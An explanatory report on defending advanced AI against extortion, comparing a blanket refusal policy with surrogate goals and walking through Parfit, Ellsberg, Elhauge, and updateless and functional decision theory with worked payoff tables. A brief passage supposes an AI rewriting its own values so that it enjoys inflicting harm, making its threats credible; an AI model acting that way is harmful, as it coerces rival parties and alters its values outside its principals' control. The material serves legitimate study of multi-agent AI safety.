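# Refusing all extortion or adopting surrogate goals: two defences against threats for advanced AI

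## Extortion and two ways to guard against it

Extortion means getting something from another party by threatening to harm it. People, firms and states have long faced it, and some researchers in AI safety expect that advanced AI systems will too. An AI that manages money or other resources has something worth taking, and a rival can put pressure on it by threatening anything it cares about. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* considers an AI that has learned what humans want and acts on it. A sufficiently powerful rival could extort this AI by threatening to do whatever would violate human preferences most effectively, such as killing people.

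This report covers two defences against extortion. The first is a refusal policy, in which the AI commits, before any threat arrives, never to give in to one. The second is a surrogate goal, which someone adds to the AI's values in the hope that rivals will aim their threats at it. Violating this added goal does no harm to anything the AI, or the people it acts for, originally cared about.

### Threats and warnings

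Both defences depend on the distinction between warnings and threats that Derek Parfit drew in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a speaker says he will do X unless the hearer does Y. The statement is a warning if X would be worse only for the hearer, and a threat if X would be worse for both. A supplier who tells a customer to match a rival's higher bid or lose the goods gives a warning, because selling to the higher bidder suits the supplier anyway. A supplier who says he will burn the goods unless the customer pays more makes a threat, because he would lose the goods too and says it only in the hope that the customer will pay.

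A threat is an announced intention to harm a target unless it complies, where inflicting the harm would also hurt the threatener. A threat is carried out when the target refuses and the threatener inflicts the harm. Some real demands, such as those backed by a strike or a legal penalty, can be hard to classify, and an AI with a policy of refusing threats would need some way to tell which demands are threats.

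### A worked example

Suppose a threatener demands 10 units of some resource from a target. If the target refuses, the threatener can inflict a loss of 100 on it but would lose 5 itself. If nobody makes a threat, both stay at 0.

| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target complies | −10 | +10 |
| Threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out | −100 | −5 |

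The proportions match a case in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it.

Compliance only moves resources from one party to the other. Carrying out the threat destroys 105 units and leaves both parties worse off than compliance or no threat would, so both have reason to avoid it. In a fourth possible outcome, the target refuses and the threatener backs down. In this simple accounting, each party then gets 0, the same as with no threat.

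The numbers are for a single encounter that nobody else observes, which is rare in practice. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a target that pays may invite others to extort it, so a target that pays 10 can end up losing much more. A threatener that follows through may make its next threat more believable, or it may lose future trading partners. The numbers can include these effects, but only if someone estimates them first.

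### Credibility and commitment

Once the target has refused, the threatener loses 5 by carrying out the threat and gains nothing in return, whereas it loses nothing by backing down. A target that expects the threatener to act sensibly at this last step therefore has reason to think the threat is empty. According to *Credible commitments*, a text on threats and promises in bargaining, a threat is a burden to its maker when it fails to influence the other side, whereas a promise is a burden when it succeeds.

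Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, argued that the threatener's main problem is making the threat plausible. He gave the text as a lecture on 10 March 1959, and the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, later reprinted it. In his model, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the answer or punish. Because punishing usually hurts the threatener too, threats are inherently implausible, and the threatener must make them plausible enough to work.

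In the example, the target loses 10 for certain if it complies. If it refuses, its expected loss is 100 multiplied by the chance that the threatener follows through. A target that considers only this encounter therefore does better to comply if it puts that chance above one in ten, so a threat can work even when the target thinks the threatener probably won't carry it out.

Ellsberg listed four ways a threatener can make its threat more credible. It can bind itself so that it cannot back down. It can put up a forfeit, so that if backing down would lose it 6 units and punishing the victim would lose it only 5, punishing becomes the better choice. It can leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be. Or it can appear irrational, and Ellsberg added that some threateners, such as Hitler, really are. He did not think logic could settle who wins such a contest, because each side's estimates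 of payoffs and risks are subjective.

The first two techniques are commitments in the ordinary sense. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, describes a commitment mechanism as a way to bind oneself more strongly to a future action so that others can see and believe it. Her example comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window has committed to not swerving. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists less drastic devices used in ordinary business, such as escrow payments, assurance contracts and legal contracts.

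Targets can use the same tools. A government that publicly announces that it never pays ransoms gives itself another reason not to pay, because it would lose face if it did.

### Refusing every threat

A refusal policy is the most general form of this kind of commitment, meant to stop rivals from making threats at all. A threatener that knows the target will refuse cannot get the +10 in the table. It gets 0 if it stays silent and at most 0 if it makes a threat. The target keeps everything, including the 10 units, when the policy works, but loses the full 100 if a threatener makes a threat anyway and carries it out.

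Parfit told a story that contains both results. Two people share a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions perfectly. One turns himself into what Parfit called a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats even at a loss to himself. He forces the other to work for him by threatening to set off a bomb that could blow up the island. Killing him would not help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. The slave escapes by becoming, just as visibly, a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores threats even when he knows that this will be worse for him. The slavery ends because threatening him is now pointless. Then the bomb's owner forgets for a moment that his companion has changed. He demands a coconut, the companion refuses, and the bomb kills them both.

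Parfit concluded that it was rational for the slave to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it. People who favour refusal often appeal to two newer theories of rational choice that reject this split between a good policy and a good act.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai invented, an agent follows the policy that looked best on its prior beliefs, before it learned what situation it is in. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, such an agent should behave as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory*. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed procedure and asks which output would be best, given that a rival who predicts the agent well is in effect working through the same procedure.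 Yudkowsky and Soares hold that FDT agents resist extortion without binding precommitments, because they can adopt the best disposition on the spot.

An AI might refuse extortion because something binds it to refuse or because its way of making decisions leads it to. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* treats a resolution to decide by UDT as a commitment in itself. The difference matters little to a rival, who wants to know whether the AI will give in.

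### Adding a surrogate goal

A surrogate goal has the more modest purpose of making carried-out threats harmless. In Baumann's illustration, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice therefore arranges to also care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Her utility function, which measures how good each outcome is for her, changes from U to U + V, where V makes the sphere a very bad outcome. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere. Alice may well pay him, since the sphere would be horrendous by her amended values. But if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes a platinum sphere and she is still alive.

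Humans can hardly rewrite their own values like this, and Baumann thought the idea more realistic for advanced AI. It first appeared in unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page from the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where he then worked. Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently arrived at something similar. Surrogate goals are now the standard example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

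*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), which tests the idea on agents that run on language models, gives a business example. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent in advance to care exactly as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on those advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead. This would cost her the same and, if the agent responds the same way to both threats, give her the same chance of driving Bob out. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

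A well-made surrogate goal changes only one entry in the table. Measured by the original goal, the target's loss from a carried-out threat falls from 100 to 0. The AI still counts that loss as 100 under its amended values, so it bargains as if 100 units were at stake. If the target complies, it still loses 10 and the threatener gains 10. If the threatener carries out the threat, it still loses 5. This works only if the threatener believes the new goal is real and prefers to target it, which requires careful design.

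A surrogate goal does not save the 10 units. Baumann said explicitly that the loss of resources to extortion, and the danger of a malicious agent growing stronger on the proceeds, would need some other remedy. But a surrogate goal gives the threatener no new grievance. Baumann called a defence threatener-neutral if it leaves threatening as attractive as before and threatener-hostile if it makes threatening less attractive. His surrogate goal, the sphere, should ideally be neutral, while he gives a strong commitment never to give in as an example of a hostile defence. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise say that a commitment to refuse every threat harms the other player, unlike a surrogate goal.

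### Commitments between AI systems

Both defences fail if the rival does not believe in them. A person who swears never to pay can change her mind later, and nobody can verify her intentions. AI systems might be more credible. Early writing on AI safety often imagined systems that read each other's source code, or let a trusted third party read it. Baumann suggested that a threatener might verify that a surrogate goal is real by running a faithful simulation of its target. He also noted that developers could give an AI such a goal from the start, since others might take a later change of values for a ruse. DiGiovanni gives the example of an AI that hands a negotiation to subagents whose instructions others can audit.

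Leskelä is doubtful about much of this. Inspecting source code suits compact, deliberately designed minds, but current methods produce large trained systems that are hard to interpret. She points out that biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still mostly do not understand how the network functions. Humans share an evolutionary history and are adapted to judging one another, so they could be better at credible honesty than AI systems that different developers trained in different ways. Even a fully readable AI might have altered something in its surroundings before the inspection. As one remedy, she considers an arbitrator, a much more powerful system that several AIs build together to check one another's commitments, though running it might take more resources than the commitments are worth.

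Her caution has some practical support. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could make credible commitments about its use of powerful AI, notes that existing training techniques sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour. It also lists several unsolved technical problems in showing another country that an AI system has a given property.

Better commitment would help extorters as well as targets. An AI that can prove it will never give in to threats may meet a rival that can prove it will always punish refusal. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers the extreme case of two agents that can simulate each other perfectly, and finds no obvious answer to which of them should give way.

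## Deciding which demands count as threats

An AI with a refusal policy has to recognise a threat before it can refuse one. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, so the AI can't identify threats from payoffs alone. If a threatener takes 10 units in return for not destroying 100, both parties prefer that deal to the destruction, just as both parties to a trade prefer it to no trade. A rule for identifying threats therefore has to compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise.

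Four cases help to compare the candidate rules:

- A seller would part with a widget for anything above $10. She tells a buyer, who values it at $20, that she won't sell for less than $16.
- A state announces that it will imprison people who commit certain crimes.
- A rival firm plans to open a shop beside the target's because the shop will make money, and offers to stay away for a fee.
- In plain blackmail, a word that writers on this subject use for extortion of any kind, a threatener demands 10 units and will otherwise destroy 100 of the target's at a cost of 5 to itself.

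Most people would presumably want an AI to bargain with the seller, respect the law, consider the rival's offer and refuse the blackmailer.

### Comparing with no dealings

The simplest rule counts a demand as a threat if the announced act would leave the target worse off than if the two parties had never dealt with each other. Under this rule, a blackmailer makes a threat but a seller who names a price does not, since a buyer who walks away still has what he had before they met.

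But prison also leaves a person worse off than having no dealings with the state, so an AI that followed this rule would treat criminal law as extortion. It would also turn down the rival firm's offer, which could be expensive. Suppose the new shop would gain the rival 20 units and cost the target 100. Any fee between 20 and 100 would leave both better off, whereas refusing would leave the target with the whole loss.

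The baseline is also hard to fix once the parties have a history. The philosopher Robert Nozick compared a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher, preferred to ask how things would stand without the proposer's own contribution. As *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, explains, a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet he is only making a poorer offer. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes a related difficulty with brinkmanship, in which one party says it will wreck a deal and hurt the other side unless it gets better terms. This sounds much like extortion, but the two differ in the default point from which one measures the harm.

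Judging a proposal by what would happen without the proposer can excuse too much. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the legal scholar Elhauge (2016) imagines Bill Gates arriving at an emergency room in need of lifesaving treatment, which the doctor will give him only for $1 billion. He would die without her, so by this rule she is making him an offer. The US Supreme Court decided a similar real case in *Post v Jones* (1856). Three whaling ships came upon a fourth, stranded on rocks in the Arctic just before winter, and bought its whale oil for very little. The buyers argued that the stranded ship was still better off than with no salvage at all. The Court rejected this argument and refused to enforce the sale.

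### Asking what the threatener would do if it expected refusal

Elhauge's test is whether the threatened act would have happened if nobody could have made the threat. He calls the threat contrived if the act would not have happened, and an uncontrived warning if it would. An AI could apply the test to its own policy by asking whether the other party would still do the harm if it had expected the AI to refuse all along. If the doctor had expected Gates to refuse, she would have treated him at her usual rate, so her demand is a threat.

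This rule works well for the rival firm. The firm would open the shop anyway, so it is giving a warning, and by paying the fee the target keeps something it would otherwise lose. But the blackmailer would have no reason to spend 5 units destroying 100 if it had expected refusal from the start.

Applying the rule requires working out what the other party prefers. Elhauge does this for a 2012 Supreme Court case about Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme that the federal government and the states fund together. Congress had told states they would lose their existing Medicaid money unless they expanded the programme. Elhauge infers that Congress liked expansion best, the existing programme second and no programme least, so it would have cut the existing money only as leverage. The Court struck that condition down, and Congress made no move to abolish Medicaid afterwards, as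 his ranking predicts. The Court did let Congress withhold new money from states that refused to expand. Elhauge considers that a warning, since Congress was willing to offer the new money only in return for expansion.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* applies similar reasoning to formulas for dividing gains. Under one of them, the CoCo value, each side has a fallback that it will carry out if talks fail, and the two split evenly whatever they gain by agreeing. A side can therefore do better by choosing a fallback that hurts the other. In the blackmail case, agreement saves the two parties a total of 105 units, and each gets half. The blackmailer ends up 47.5 ahead and the target 47.5 behind, even though the blackmailer offers only to refrain from carrying out the threat. The essay objects that an opponent picks such a fallback only because it knows the target will give in.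 A target should take a fallback seriously only if the opponent would choose it for its own sake.

The rule fails in the widget sale. If the seller expected the buyer to refuse $16 but pay $12, she would sell for $12, so her refusal to take less than $16 counts as a threat. A buyer's refusal to pay more than $14 also counts as one, since he would pay $18 if he had to. Two AIs that treat every firm price as a threat can never agree on a price between $10 and $20, and they lose the $10 of value that the sale would have created. Elhauge accepts that his test doesn't help here. Both sides in such a negotiation are bound to make contrived threats, and the law enforces whatever they agree. The problem disappears if the seller has another buyer at $16, because then she would walk away from a lower offer.

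One repair is to count a demand as a threat only if it meets both conditions, meaning that the threatened act would leave the target worse off than having no dealings with the threatener, and that the threatener would not carry it out if it expected the target to refuse. Haggling then no longer counts as a threat, but neither do the demands of the doctor and the whalers. Another repair is for the AI to accept any firm price that leaves it a fair share, though two agents with different standards of fairness can still end up in conflict.

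### Asking whether the act costs the threatener

Parfit's distinction between threats and warnings suggests a rule based only on whether the act would hurt the party announcing it. This is easier to apply, because the AI only has to estimate how much the act would hurt that party, not how that party would have behaved in other circumstances. The rival firm profits from its shop, so it is giving a warning. The blackmailer loses 5, so it is making a threat. But the seller loses a profitable sale if she walks away, so haggling counts as a threat under this rule too.

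The AI could mistake a threat for a warning if it measured the threatener's losses too late. Once the threatener had put up a forfeit of the kind Ellsberg described, it would lose less by punishing the victim than by backing down. Elhauge criticises the economist Thomas Schelling on this point, because Schelling's baseline is the moment just before the threat, when a threatener may already have bound itself. Elhauge treats such commitments as part of the threat if the threatener would not have made them without the chance to threaten someone.

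An AI might go further and change its own values so that it enjoyed causing the harm. Its target could reply that the AI would never have made the change if it had expected refusal, but the target would need to know the AI's history to know this.

A refusal policy can look like a threat under the cost rule, because the target announces that it will risk losing 100 to avoid paying 10, and its refusal denies the threatener that 10. But the refusal leaves the threatener no worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other, which is a good reason to keep that baseline in the rule.

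### Punishment and deterrence

Punishment is the most awkward of the four cases. A state that locks up a violent offender to keep him off the streets would do so even if it expected to deter nobody, so telling him about the sentence beforehand is a warning rather than a threat. But imprisoning tax evaders costs the state money and achieves little unless fear of prison makes other people pay their taxes, so announcing that penalty seems closer to a threat.

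| Case | Worse than no dealings? | Would not happen if the threatener expected refusal? | Costs the threatener? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's firm price | No threat | Threat | Threat |
| Punishment for crime | Threat | Threat if its only use is to deter | Usually a threat |
| Rival's own plans | Threat | No threat | No threat |
| Plain blackmail | Threat | Threat | Threat, unless a forfeit makes backing down dearer |

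*Factors of extortion scenarios* treats retaliation as a separate category, in which one party carries out a harmful act only if the other does something harmful or uncooperative. It suggests that people accept retaliation for practical reasons, since extortion leaves most agents worse off, whereas the possibility of retaliation can keep them cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar defence of state coercion, that it prevents private violence and lets people who are not friends or relatives live and work together. The line between extortion and retaliation is still blurred. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion of a pure egoist, who would otherwise have walked past, but the average person benefits from it.

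An AI could adopt the rule of complying with penalties whose existence is good for most agents. It would then have to judge what is good for most agents, and a rival might disagree with its judgement. An AI that tried to deter extorters by promising to punish them would have the same problem, because a rival that disagreed about who had started the quarrel would see the promise as extortion.

Elhauge objects that Nozick, who used a moral baseline of this sort, never defined what morality requires. Elhauge also argues that if the other party really would do the immoral thing without a deal, refusing to deal only ensures that it happens.

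### Errors in both directions

Each of these rules is a proxy for whether the AI does better when others expect it to refuse. The AI benefits if that expectation deters a blackmailer, but misses a beneficial trade if it deters a trader. To apply this test directly, the AI would have to forecast how each rival would react, which is harder than classifying the demand.

If the rule is too broad, the AI loses ordinary bargains, as with the two hagglers, and if it is too narrow, rivals can disguise extortion as an offer. Elhauge describes a seller who leads a buyer to expect the market price, waits until the buyer has given up his other options, and then asks for more. An AI that looked only at the present situation would see a high price from the one remaining seller and might well pay it.

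Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, has suggested using a classifier to decide which demands count as threats. His agent maximises expected utility but also has a nearly absolute rule against letting others exploit it. Whenever it considers an action, it runs the classifier on the imagined situation to check for exploitation, and it avoids any action that scores too high. Alternatively, the designers could attach an enormous negative utility to being exploited, which he suspected might be equivalent.

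Such an agent is only as safe as its classifier. Kokotajlo's main worry was adversarial examples, which are exploitative deals that the classifier fails to flag. A rival that could simulate the agent in detail might search through huge numbers of offers until it found one. He thought an agent facing a rival that capable was probably in trouble whatever it did. As a partial fix, the classifier could treat any offer found through such a search as exploitation, so that the agent would be vulnerable only if it didn't know about the simulation. The agent could also revise the classifier through moral reasoning, provided it applied the classifier to that reasoning too. Treating offers found by search as exploitation could cause false alarms, because an honest negotiator also has reason to model the other side before making an offer. Kokotajlo recognised that a clumsy classifier might do the agent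 considerable harm in other ways.

Some surrogate goals also require the AI to detect threats. Baumann considers one that stays dormant until someone makes a threat, so that it cannot interfere with the AI's other aims. The AI then has to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade, which he thinks is quite difficult. If it misses a threat, the goal stays dormant and the threatener can still harm what the AI originally cared about. A surrogate goal that is always active avoids this problem, but it has to concern something very rare, such as his platinum sphere, so that it doesn't affect what the AI ordinarily does.

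### Rivals with real interests

Many conflicts don't fit neatly into any one category in the table. *Iran and FDT* calls Iran the closest real example of a state that never gives in, and argues that this policy has brought it decades of sanctions and bombing, a ruined economy and the emigration of many of its richest and best-educated citizens. One reason the essay gives is that Iran's opponents have real interests in its nuclear programme and regional proxies, so they are not simply blackmailers. When both sides have something at stake, selective concessions can work better than refusing every demand.

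According to a reply to the essay, FDT recommends refusal only against opponents who simulate the agent well and act on the result, a condition that is almost never met. If so, Iran's troubles are not evidence against FDT, but FDT also offers little guidance to anyone facing an ordinary rival.

Iran's record is weak evidence about refusal policies. The essay compares it with an imagined history in which Iran hired lobbyists and appeared harmless, and concedes that Iran's stance grew out of domestic politics, not deliberate strategy. The argument about real interests is stronger because it needs only the arithmetic of the rival's shop example, in which the target refused all demands and lost 100 units that a smaller fee would have saved.

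A single dispute can also contain both kinds of demand. A government might intend to bomb a nuclear site for its own security whatever it was offered, while keeping up sanctions only to win concessions, even though they hurt its own companies. The target would then bargain over the bombing but refuse to concede anything to end the sanctions, much as the Medicaid ruling treated the old money and the new money differently. But a rival that knows an AI sorts demands this way has a reason to exaggerate what it would gain from acting. A rival that would lose 5 units by opening the shop can still collect its fee by persuading the target that it would gain 20.

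## Why updateless and functional decision theory recommend refusal

Once an AI has received a believable threat and correctly recognised it as one, giving in usually leads to a better outcome than refusing. But if the AI compares its options before any threat arrives, it can also consider how its policy affects the chance of being threatened, and refusal may then be the better policy. Updateless and functional decision theory favour refusal because they still use this earlier comparison after a threat has arrived.

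### Comparing acts after the threat

Suppose the threatener in the example, which demands 10 units and can inflict a loss of 100, has bound itself to punish refusal. The target then loses 10 if it pays and 100 if it refuses, so it pays.

*The Blackmail Equation*, a write-up of a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop, tells the same story about a Countess and a stranger who knows of her affair. The stranger only has to commit himself credibly to revealing the affair unless she pays. She generally pays, so he doesn't have to reveal it. This works even if the blackmailer is her lover, whom the revelation would also ruin.

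The two standard theories of rational choice both recommend paying once a threat has been made. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act that would cause the best outcome. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act that it would be best news to learn it had performed. Paying has better effects than refusing and is also better news. An agent with a reputation for refusing might never have been threatened, but under either theory that is no reason to refuse at this stage.

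A threatener can follow this reasoning as easily as the target can, and makes the threat because it foresees that the target will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT and EDT agents would both pay for a device that bound them to refuse, if they were offered it early enough.

### Comparing policies before the threat

A policy assigns a response to each situation an agent might face. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the forum post in which Dai introduced what became UDT, proposed choosing responses in this way. It describes an agent as an algorithm, S, that takes its memories and observations as input and returns a decision. The world is a larger program that runs S in one or more places. S finds every place where the program would run it on the present input, and returns the output that makes the whole program go best. S does not first use its observations to rule out the other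 ways things might have gone.

Dai's example shows how this can lead an agent to accept a loss. An AI has $100, and someone tosses a coin. On heads, the AI must decide whether to give the $100 away. On tails, a predictor pays it $10,000, but only if the AI would have given the money away on heads. An AI that sees heads and considers only what happens next will keep its $100. But if the predictor is perfect, a policy of giving leaves the AI with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of keeping leaves it with $100 either way. The UDT agent therefore gives the money away even when it sees heads.

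Extortion has the same structure, except that the costly act is refusing. Suppose the threatener predicts how the target would respond to a threat, and makes one only if it expects payment. In the 10/100/5 example, the target reasons as follows:

1. If its policy is to pay, the threatener foresees this and makes the threat, and the target loses 10.
2. If its policy is to refuse, the threatener foresees that instead and stays silent, and the target loses nothing.
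3. Refusing is therefore the better policy.

If a threat arrives anyway, the UDT agent goes through the same three steps and still refuses. The agent has learned more about which situation it is in, but its comparison of policies doesn't depend on that information.

FDT reaches the same answer by asking what else depends on the agent's way of deciding. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly they must both show 7336. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. A threatener with a good model of its target has, in effect, a second calculator working on the same sum. In simplified notation, the two theories differ in what they vary:

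- CDT picks the act *a* that maximises E[V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*].
- FDT picks the act *a* that maximises E[V | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*)].

Here V is the value of the outcome, E is its expected value, and *x* is what the agent has observed. "Do" means setting one quantity and recalculating everything that depends on it. A CDT agent sets its own act and holds the threatener's past prediction fixed. An FDT agent sets the output of its decision procedure, which changes both its act and any accurate prediction of that act, without any signal travelling back in time. It therefore doesn't consider cases in which it refuses although a reliable predictor expected it to pay.

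In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares add that their preferred version of FDT chooses whole policies, as UDT does. They use the simpler version in the paper because the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents.

### The mechanical blackmail case

Their main example of extortion involves a blackmailer with information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She is a perfect predictor of the agent and starts the program only if she expects the agent to pay. The program then sends the agent a blackmail letter.

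This set-up removes any doubt that she will follow through. The CDT and EDT agents therefore compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pay. The FDT agent compares a world in which its procedure returns "pay", where it gets the letter and loses $1,000, with one in which its procedure returns "refuse" and no letter comes. It refuses, and the blackmailer, foreseeing this, doesn't send the letter.

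With a perfect predictor, an agent that refuses never actually receives the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also consider a blackmailer who mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. An agent that pays always gets the letter and loses $1,000, while an agent that refuses gets it 9 times in 10,000 and loses $1,000,000 each time, an average loss of $900. The FDT agent refuses even when it has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

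The agent would pay if the error rate were slightly higher. The break-even point is 0.1%, where refusing costs $1,000 on average, the same as paying. The paper gives 0.011% as an error rate at which the agent pays, but this looks like a misprint for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 on average.

### How accurate the prediction must be

The paper assumes that the blackmailer never overlooks an agent that would pay. A more even-handed assumption is that she predicts payers and refusers equally well, with accuracy *a*. A payer then receives a threat with probability *a*, and a refuser with probability 1 − *a*. Refusing is better if

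(1 − *a*) × 1,000,000 < *a* × 1,000,

which requires *a* to exceed 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 99.9%. A blackmailer who was right 99% of the time would not be accurate enough. Against her, refusers would lose $10,000 on average and payers only $990.

The 10/100/5 example is less demanding because the harm is only ten times the payment. Refusing is better if (1 − *a*) × 100 < *a* × 10, so *a* must exceed 100/110, or about 91%.

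| Target's policy | Loss once the threat has arrived | Expected loss beforehand, accuracy *a* | At 95% | At 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10 | 10*a* | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100(1 − *a*) | 5 | 15 |

These figures are for a threatener that always punishes refusal and a target that either always pays or always refuses, though a target could also refuse with some probability. They also leave out how the target's reputation would affect later threateners.

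Accuracy matters only because it determines how much more often payers receive threats than refusers do. Refusing is better if the chance that a refuser receives a threat, divided by the chance that a payer does, is smaller than the payment divided by the harm. In the 10/100/5 example, refusers must receive threats less than a tenth as often as payers. The more a threatener can destroy relative to what it asks for, the harder this condition is to meet. Lowering the demand from 10 to 1 raises the required accuracy from about 91% to about 99%.

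Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail is a favourable case for refusal in one respect, because a refusal would cost the blackmailer $1,000,000 too. She profits on average only if she is more than 99.9% sure of payment. The threatener in the 10/100/5 example gains 10 if the target complies and loses only 5 from punishing a refusal, so it gains on average if it sees more than a one in three chance of compliance. It could therefore threaten many targets that it expects to refuse.

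### Why FDT does not say "never give in"

An FDT agent gives in to some threateners whose predictions fall below the accuracy threshold, but an agent following the refusal policy defined at the outset rejects every threat, however poorly the threatener predicts.

Accurate prediction alone also doesn't justify refusal. Suppose a gang sends the same demand to every firm in a city because 19 firms in 20 pay. It always expects payment and is right 95% of the time, which is above the 91% threshold. But it threatens refusers as often as payers, so no firm can avoid the demand by having a policy of refusing. An FDT agent that understood this would pay 10 to avoid losing 100, unless its refusal would influence someone else. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction between a predictor, whose forecast depends on how the agent decides, and a mere statistical correlation.

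An AI therefore needs another reason to refuse threats from rivals that do not respond to predictions of its behaviour. For example, a simple rule might be easier for others to verify, or the AI might be unable to tell which threateners have modelled it.

FDT also goes further than an ordinary commitment, because it recommends refusal even when the commitment would have come too late. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent that could rewrite itself would stop using CDT for future problems of this kind but keep using it for any already under way. If a blackmailer had studied the agent before the rewrite and based her threat on what she found, the agent would still pay her. An FDT agent would refuse, because her prediction depended on its decision procedure even if it had not yet made any commitment.

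### Parfit's threat-ignorer

An agent that follows this advice will occasionally refuse a threatener who wrongly expected it to give in, and will then suffer the full harm. Parfit used his story of the bomb and the coconut to argue that such a refusal is irrational, even if the agent was right to become disposed to refuse.

The slave in the story can't be certain that becoming a threat-ignorer will free him, because the bomb's owner might make a new threat. But doing so would clearly be worse for the owner, so the risk is small and the likely gain is enormous. Parfit thought it rational for the slave to make the change, and even to make himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational. When the owner forgets about the change and demands the coconut, the slave knows the owner will carry out his threat, but refuses anyway because he believes that ignoring threats is always rational.

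Parfit called the slave "rationally irrational". The slave's refusal was disastrous for him and better for no one. The slave had good reason to make himself believe that ignoring threats is rational, but a belief can be useful without being true. Parfit therefore rejected the principle that if it is rational to make oneself believe that some way of acting is rational, it is rational to act that way.

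In the accuracy calculation, the owner's lapse counts as a wrong prediction. The slave accepted a small risk of this in return for almost certain freedom, and he was unlucky. The explosion is therefore no evidence that he chose the wrong policy, and Parfit did not claim that it was. He asked whether the slave should keep to the policy once he knows it has failed.

The philosopher David Gauthier had argued that he should, because an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to acquire. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, reports that Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion about the island. He later revised his view, adding that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit then changed the story so that being a threat-ignorer once saved the slave's life, and a rescue party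 has just landed. The disposition has been good for him overall, so he should apparently still refuse to hand over the coconut, even though he would soon be free if he gave it up.

Gauthier later withdrew his defence of acting on threats. MacIntosh (2013) says in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that Gauthier came to hold that an agent should carry out an intention only if it still expects to end up better off than if it had never formed the intention. Gauthier was writing about threats to retaliate, but by the same test the islander should give up the coconut, since in Parfit's story even the slave's life is worth living. MacIntosh objects that on this view an agent who badly wants to prevent harm can't deter it, because the agent can't sincerely intend to do what deterrence requires.

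Yudkowsky and Soares reject the distinction between rational policies and rational acts. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as if one had done so. They add that binding oneself takes foresight and can use up resources. They prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that recommend their own use. Causal decision theory fails this test because it recommends replacing itself.

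The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a way to accept the policy without settling what "rational" means. An agent can commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It will then refuse the blackmailer, as FDT advises, even if it agrees with Parfit that the refusal is irrational when the time comes. The post tests this on a scenario in which someone must choose between a box with a visible bomb in it and a box that would only cover his home in glitter. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it expected him to choose the glitter. Under the commitment, he must take the bomb and burn to death, because the policy of choosing that box would almost always have let him avoid both the bomb and the glitter. The post concedes that whether a real person could go through with this is an empirical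 question.

This dispute has practical consequences for an AI that others want to rely on. If the AI agrees with Parfit and remains free to reconsider, it will see good reason to give in once a threat has arrived. A threatener that foresees this will make the threat. An AI that agrees with Parfit therefore needs something that binds it to refuse, whereas an AI that really decides by FDT does not.

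### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He describes a victim who has done something that would ruin him if it became public. A blackmailer will keep quiet in return for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting her victims but not infallible, and the victim is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so he gains no useful reputation by refusing. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. FDT advises refusal because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail, but Schwarz objects that this victim already faces it.

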